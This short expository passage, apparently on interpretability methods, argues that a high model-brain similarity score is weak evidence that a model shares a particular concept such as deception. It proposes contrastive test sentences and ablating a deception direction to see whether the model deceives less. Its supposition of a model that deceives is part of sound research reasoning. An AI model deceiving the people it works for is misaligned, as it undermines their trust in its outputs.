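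A high overall score would be weak evidence about any single concept. Suppose researchers compare a model with a brain on 1,000 sentences, ten of which involve deception. Only about 2% of sentence pairs include one of those ten, so the model could represent deception quite differently from a human and still score well. To show that the two share the concept, researchers would have to test sentences about deception against close alternatives, such as honest mistakes. They could also remove the matching direction from the model and check whether it deceives less.
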